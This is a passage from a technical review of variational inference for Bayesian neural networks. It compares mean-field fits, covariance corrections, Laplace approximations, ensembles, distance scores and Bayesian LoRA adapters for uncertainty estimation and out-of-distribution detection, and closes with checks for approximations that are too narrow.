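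Two further requirements make linear response hard to use with neural networks. The fit must be at a true optimum, and Giordano and colleagues found that stochastic optimisers typically stop too far from one. When H is too large to invert, each quantity of interest also requires solving a separate linear system iteratively. A detector would have to do this for every output at every new input.

Han and Yang propose a different correction, the variational weighted likelihood bootstrap. It gives each observation a random weight, refits the mean-field approximation, and keeps only its centre. The spread of the centres across many refits approximates the posterior. The method works because the centre closely follows the maximum likelihood estimate, which varies under random reweighting by about the width of the posterior. Each sample requires a complete refit, but the refits can run in parallel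 and need no tuning.

The bootstrap can miss uncertainty about anything the data leave undetermined. In the two-weight example, the observations contain no information about the difference between the weights, and the prior is centred at zero, so the two weights are equal in every refit. The centres vary along (1, 1) but not along (1, −1), where the exact variance is 1. A detector would therefore treat the unobserved direction as the most certain. Han and Yang's theory excludes this case because it assumes that the data determine every parameter.

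### Keeping some of the correlations

A full covariance matrix has far too many entries for a large network. A common compromise adds K shared directions of variation to a diagonal matrix, which needs K + 2 numbers per weight, or 12 million for a million weights when K is 10. In the two-weight example, one extra direction is enough:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.55&-0.45\\-0.45&0.55\end{bmatrix}=0.1\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}+0.45\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

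Adding directions to the covariance matrix is less promising when the weights greatly outnumber the directions in the data, because extra directions can only add variance. With 1,024 weights and one observed direction, the exact posterior is narrow in that direction and wide in the other 1,023, so matching it exactly requires 1,023 extra directions. If we add directions to the precision matrix instead, one is enough, because the exact precision matrix is the identity plus a single term for the data.

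Chen, Nott and Tan (2025), in *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference*, also work with the precision matrix. In many statistical models, some pairs of parameters are independent once the others are known, and the corresponding entries of the precision matrix are zero. Leaving out those entries saves computation without losing any correlation. The approach suits models with a known structure, such as the advertising model, but a neural network rarely has a pattern of zeros that is known in advance.

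*A variational Bayes approach to inference for low-dimensional parameters* (2024) considers regressions with very many coefficients, only a few of which are of interest. Its method changes coordinates so that those few are no longer correlated with the rest, keeps their full covariance, and uses a mean-field approximation for the others. This gives reliable uncertainty estimates for the chosen coefficients with about the usual amount of computation. It helps less with detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the predictive variance at a new input depends on all the coefficients.

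Fadel and colleagues designed VIKING for neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same function. In a network that computes w₁ψ(w₂x) with a ReLU activation ψ, doubling w₂ and halving w₁ changes nothing. Independent weights cannot vary together in this way. VIKING therefore divides the space of weights into directions that leave the loss on the training data unchanged, at least for small steps, and directions that change it. Each group gets a single variance:

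$$\Sigma=\sigma_{\mathrm{ker}}^2\,P+\sigma_{\mathrm{im}}^2\,(I-P)$$

The matrix P projects onto the directions that do not affect the training loss. In the two-weight example, that direction is (1, −1), and setting the two variances to 1 and 0.1 gives the exact posterior. When the data determine some directions better than others, the single value σ²_im cannot match the posterior variance in all of them.

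P is too large to store, so VIKING uses an iterative method to compute its effect on a random vector. Fadel and colleagues used ten iterations, each requiring a backward pass through the network, whereas ordinary training requires one backward pass per step. They trained a network with 21.7 million weights this way. In their main small-image experiments, they also multiplied the KL term by 0.0001 or less because the full term tended to dominate the objective. The resulting widths therefore depend heavily on tuning and may not match those of the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

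Miani and colleagues' method starts from a trained network and samples only in directions that leave the training loss unchanged. The next table gives AUROCs from their detection tests, averaged over three unfamiliar datasets for each training set.

| Method | Trained on digits | Trained on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.917 | 0.726 |
| IVON (mean-field) | 0.937 | 0.802 |
| VIKING | 0.950 | 0.885 |
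| Miani and colleagues | 0.883 | 0.916 |
| SWAG | 0.898 | 0.697 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 0.778 | 0.764 |

Both methods that use the special directions beat mean-field inference by a wide margin on clothing. On digits, VIKING was only slightly better than mean-field inference, and Miani and colleagues' method was worse. The tuning favoured VIKING, since Fadel and colleagues searched 72 combinations of settings for it and only 12 for IVON. They took the scores of the other Bayesian baselines from earlier work. The table supports the idea that correlations help detection, but it does not show how much they help for the same amount of computation.

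### Changing the objective or the temperature

In the two-weight example, changing the objective or the temperature cannot restore the ranking of inputs, because any distribution that treats the weights as independent gives the observed and unobserved directions the same variance. Some objectives also make the approximation narrower than KL(q||p) does. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian posterior, the Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of the two log densities without weighting, never gives a larger variance than KL(q||p). In the example, it gives each weight a variance of 0.14 instead of 0.18.

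Changing the objective can recover more uncertainty if the variational family is also richer. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* starts from an ordinary variational fit and adds one Gaussian at a time, choosing each to reduce the forward KL, KL(p||q). The mixture can cover several peaks and represent correlations. The method estimates the forward KL without posterior samples by drawing from the current mixture and weighting the draws by p/q.

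The number of samples this weighting needs grows exponentially with KL(p||q). For the two weights, the divergence between the posterior and the mean-field fit is 1.47 nats, which gives a factor of about 4. For twenty weights in ten such pairs, it is 14.7 nats, which gives a factor of about 2.5 million. The paper reports results competitive with HMC on regression tasks with Bayesian neural networks, but this growth is a serious obstacle for a network with millions of weights.

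### Working with functions instead of weights

Function-space variational inference replaces the prior over weights with a prior over the functions that a network computes. This prior can be, for example, a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, whose exact posterior becomes uncertain away from the data. The usual priors on weights do not guarantee this behaviour, however accurately the posterior over weights is approximated.

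The KL divergence between two distributions over functions can be infinite. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes piecewise linear functions, and an RBF Gaussian process prior assigns zero probability to all such functions, which makes the divergence infinite. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this by defining the prior over functions with the same architecture and a different distribution over its weights. The divergence is then finite whenever the divergence between the two weight distributions is finite, but the method can't use Gaussian process priors.

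Cinquin and Bamler keep those priors in *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024). Their regularised divergence in effect adds a small constant to the variances of both the approximate posterior q and the prior. Suppose that in some direction q has variance 0.1 and the prior has zero variance. The ordinary divergence is infinite, but adding 0.01 to both variances makes it 3.8 nats, and adding 0.001 makes it 48 nats. The choice of constant therefore strongly affects how much the prior constrains the network.

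In practice, these methods compare functions at a finite set of inputs. The prior has little direct influence far from those inputs, and the user must choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. A function-space objective also keeps the restrictions of a mean-field family. Odgers and colleagues point out that in linear regression each function corresponds to exactly one setting of the weights, so the function-space and weight-space objectives are equivalent. With the same prior and independent weights, the two-weight example would still have a variance of 0.18 in both directions.

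### Laplace approximations and ensembles

Giordano and colleagues show that a Laplace approximation with the full Hessian is equivalent to linear response applied to a variational family of point masses. It therefore needs accurate means as much as linear response does, but its only estimate of the mean is the posterior's peak.

That estimate can be very poor. In the advertising model, the most probable parameter setting implied that the advertisers' effects had a standard deviation of 0.03, whereas MCMC gave about 1.1 and the mean-field fit was similar. A Gaussian around that peak would have described advertisers as nearly identical. For neural networks, however, a linearised Laplace approximation did far better than mean-field inference when Foong and colleagues held out the middle of the data in regression tests.

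Applying the approximation to only the last layer makes the full covariance matrix small enough to use. For a layer that connects 512 features to 10 classes, which has 5,120 weights, the matrix needs about 13 million numbers. The earlier layers then have no uncertainty, so an unfamiliar image whose features resemble those of the training images will look familiar. The last-layer method had the lowest AUROC on digits in Fadel and colleagues' tests, although its scores varied widely between runs.

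A deep ensemble combines several trained networks instead of approximating the posterior near one solution. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes ensembles as the empirical state of the art at large scale. An ensemble of M networks needs M times the training and storage of one network, and M forward passes per prediction. Sampling methods such as mean-field inference also need many passes per prediction, so ensembles are mainly worse in training and storage.

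The two-weight example partly explains why random starts can produce useful disagreement. Every observation is at (1, 1)/√2, so gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights only along (1, 1). Each model fits the data but keeps its initial difference between the two weights. If the starting weights are independent with variance 1, the models in the ensemble agree in the observed direction and have a variance of 1 in the unobserved one.

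This ranking is correct, but the variances do not come from Bayes' rule. The exact variance in the observed direction is 0.1, and the ensemble matches the exact variance in the other direction only because the starting weights have the same variance as the prior. If training also penalises large weights, every model eventually reaches the same solution, so the models no longer disagree. Neural networks usually still disagree somewhat with such a penalty, because different starting weights lead to different solutions.

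Fadel and colleagues compared VIKING with an ensemble of five networks on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble classified 91.9% correctly and VIKING 87.7%, but VIKING had the lower calibration error (0.041 against 0.064). They left the ensemble out of their detection test. Another baseline, a sampling method called SGLD, received about as much training as VIKING and reached only 49.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It had probably not converged, so this result is weak evidence of how well sampling would work with more computation.

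### Using a distance as the score

A detector can also work without model uncertainty. One method stores the network's internal features or outputs for the training images, then measures how far a new image's values are from their nearest neighbours in that set. This requires one network, one forward pass, and a search through the stored values.

Raina and Schmah included such a score in their experiments on handwritten digits, measuring the distance between a new image's logits and those of its k-th nearest training image. For the mean-field network, the distance uses logits averaged over 500 weight samples. The table compares the score's AUROC, averaged over their four unfamiliar datasets, with those of the entropy scores reported earlier.

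| Training images | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, distance | Mean-field, predictive entropy | Mean-field, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With 500 training images, changing the score improved the ordinary network as much as adding a mean-field posterior did, so much of the posterior's apparent advantage in that experiment came from comparing it with a weak score. With more images, the mean-field network's predictive entropy was a better score than either distance, so the posterior still helped.

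Distance scores can also miss unfamiliar inputs. With 500 training images, the ordinary network's distance score had an AUROC of 0.99 on characters from 50 alphabets but only 0.77 on clothing and on Japanese characters. The score also depends on which features the network has kept, so an input that differs from the training data only in other features, such as the dog that resembles a truck, can have a small distance as well as a confident prediction.

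### Large networks

IVON makes mean-field inference affordable for large networks. Its main difficulty is to estimate the curvature of the loss for each weight, which determines the variance that the weight should have. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) describes how IVON obtains it from the ordinary gradient. IVON draws a weight w from a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, computes the gradient of the loss ℓ there, and forms

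$$\hat h=\nabla\ell(w)\,\frac{w-m}{v}$$

For a loss of ½hw², the gradient is hw, and IVON's curvature estimate, averaged over the random draws, is exactly h. The estimate adds only a few multiplications per weight, so a training step takes about as much compute as with Adam, a standard optimiser. IVON then sets the variance of each weight to roughly the inverse of its curvature, including a term for the prior. This is the precision-matching rule, so IVON retains the errors of a mean-field approximation.

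In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) used IVON to train the language model GPT-2 and large image classifiers from scratch. IVON consistently matched or outperformed Adam and gave better predictive uncertainty. This is strong evidence that mean-field training need not harm a large network, but it does not show that the learned variances are close to those of the exact posterior. Fadel and colleagues found that IVON gave nearly the same variance to every weight of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which suggests it had learned little about which weights the data determine.

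Later results on IVON are mixed. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) uses it to train transformers that make predictions from tables of data. On 170 classification datasets, the smallest model's average log predictive density was −0.446 with its mean weights and −0.449 with predictions averaged over 64 weight samples, so 64 times the computation brought no gain. In *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, averaging samples raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 images from 59.9% to 60.7%.

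Reliability can be a problem even in small networks. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) tested IVON on a network with 83 weights and 200 observations. IVON failed on 14 of 20 random seeds, while the paper's own method succeeded on all 20. The best IVON run from a search over 160 settings fit the training data more closely than the paper's method, so the difference was in reliability and the amount of tuning.

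### Bayesian adapters for language models

Treating every weight of a large language model as uncertain is expensive, so most Bayesian work on these models uses adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

A pretrained weight matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, explains that a Bayesian adapter replaces one or both of the learned matrices A and B with a distribution and averages predictions over samples from it. This distribution leaves out uncertainty about W₀, so it can represent uncertainty about what the fine-tuning data imply but not about what the model learned before.

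The methods differ mainly in what they treat as random. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) randomizes which of the adapter's components are active. One of its baselines, BLoB, puts a Gaussian on the adapter's matrix A and keeps matrix B fixed. Another, TFB, converts a trained adapter into a Bayesian one without more gradient training. The sampling methods draw 10 samples per prediction by default, which takes as many forward passes as an ensemble of ten adapters.

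*BaLoRA* (2026) adds a small network that scales the variance of A according to the input. The mean prediction is the same as an ordinary adapter's, so one can merge the adapter into the model and predict without extra compute, but the merged model gives no uncertainty estimate. The small network also learns the scaling from the training data, so the scaling may be unreliable on inputs unlike that data.

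*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares Bayesian training with a Laplace approximation applied after training. The Laplace approximation was better calibrated on questions like the training data and on slightly different ones. On four more distant subjects, Bayesian training was better calibrated for computer science, law and health, but the Laplace approximation was better for engineering. The paper's explanation is that the Laplace method learns a fixed rescaling, which no longer fits when the inputs change a lot. Odgers and colleagues found that familiar and unfamiliar inputs need different temperatures, which also suggests that a fixed rescaling would not fit both.

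These experiments measure whether the model answers unfamiliar questions with suitable confidence, not whether it recognises them as unfamiliar. A fair detection test would give each method the same training time and the same number of tuning runs and forward passes. It would also include an ensemble of adapters and a feature distance from a single adapter, which takes little compute.

### Signs that a fit is too narrow

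A user can check for some of these problems without computing the exact posterior. One way is to compare the variances from linear response with those of q, which are 0.55 and 0.18 respectively in the two-weight example. Giordano and colleagues point out that any discrepancy indicates an inadequate approximation.

Another check compares the importance-sampling ratios p/q across samples from q. It doesn't require knowing the evidence, which scales every ratio equally. If q is accurate, the ratios are nearly equal, but if q is much too narrow, a few are enormous. For Gaussians, the variance of the ratios is infinite whenever q has less than half the posterior's variance in some direction. In the two-weight example, q has 18% of the posterior's variance along (1, −1), so the check would reveal that q is too narrow, given enough samples. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the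 Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* recommends this kind of check over the value of the reverse KL, which is hard to relate to the accuracy of any particular estimate.

Neither check will find a distant peak that q has missed. If the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks and q matches one of them, p/q is one half at practically every sample, and linear response returns the variance of that peak alone. Fitting q again from several starting points may reveal the other peak. For a neural network, different starting points nearly always lead to different weights, so comparing the predictions is more useful than comparing the weights.

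Simulation gives a more direct test. Each run draws parameters from the prior, generates a dataset from them, fits q, and records whether its 95% interval contains the true value. Over many runs, the interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. In the two-weight example, the interval for each weight would do so only 74% of the time. The same test works for predictions. The interval for the model's output would contain the true value 99% of the time in the observed direction and 60% of the time in the unobserved one. A user who tested only familiar inputs would therefore conclude that the fit was too cautious. The test requires many fits, which is practical for a small model but not for a large network.
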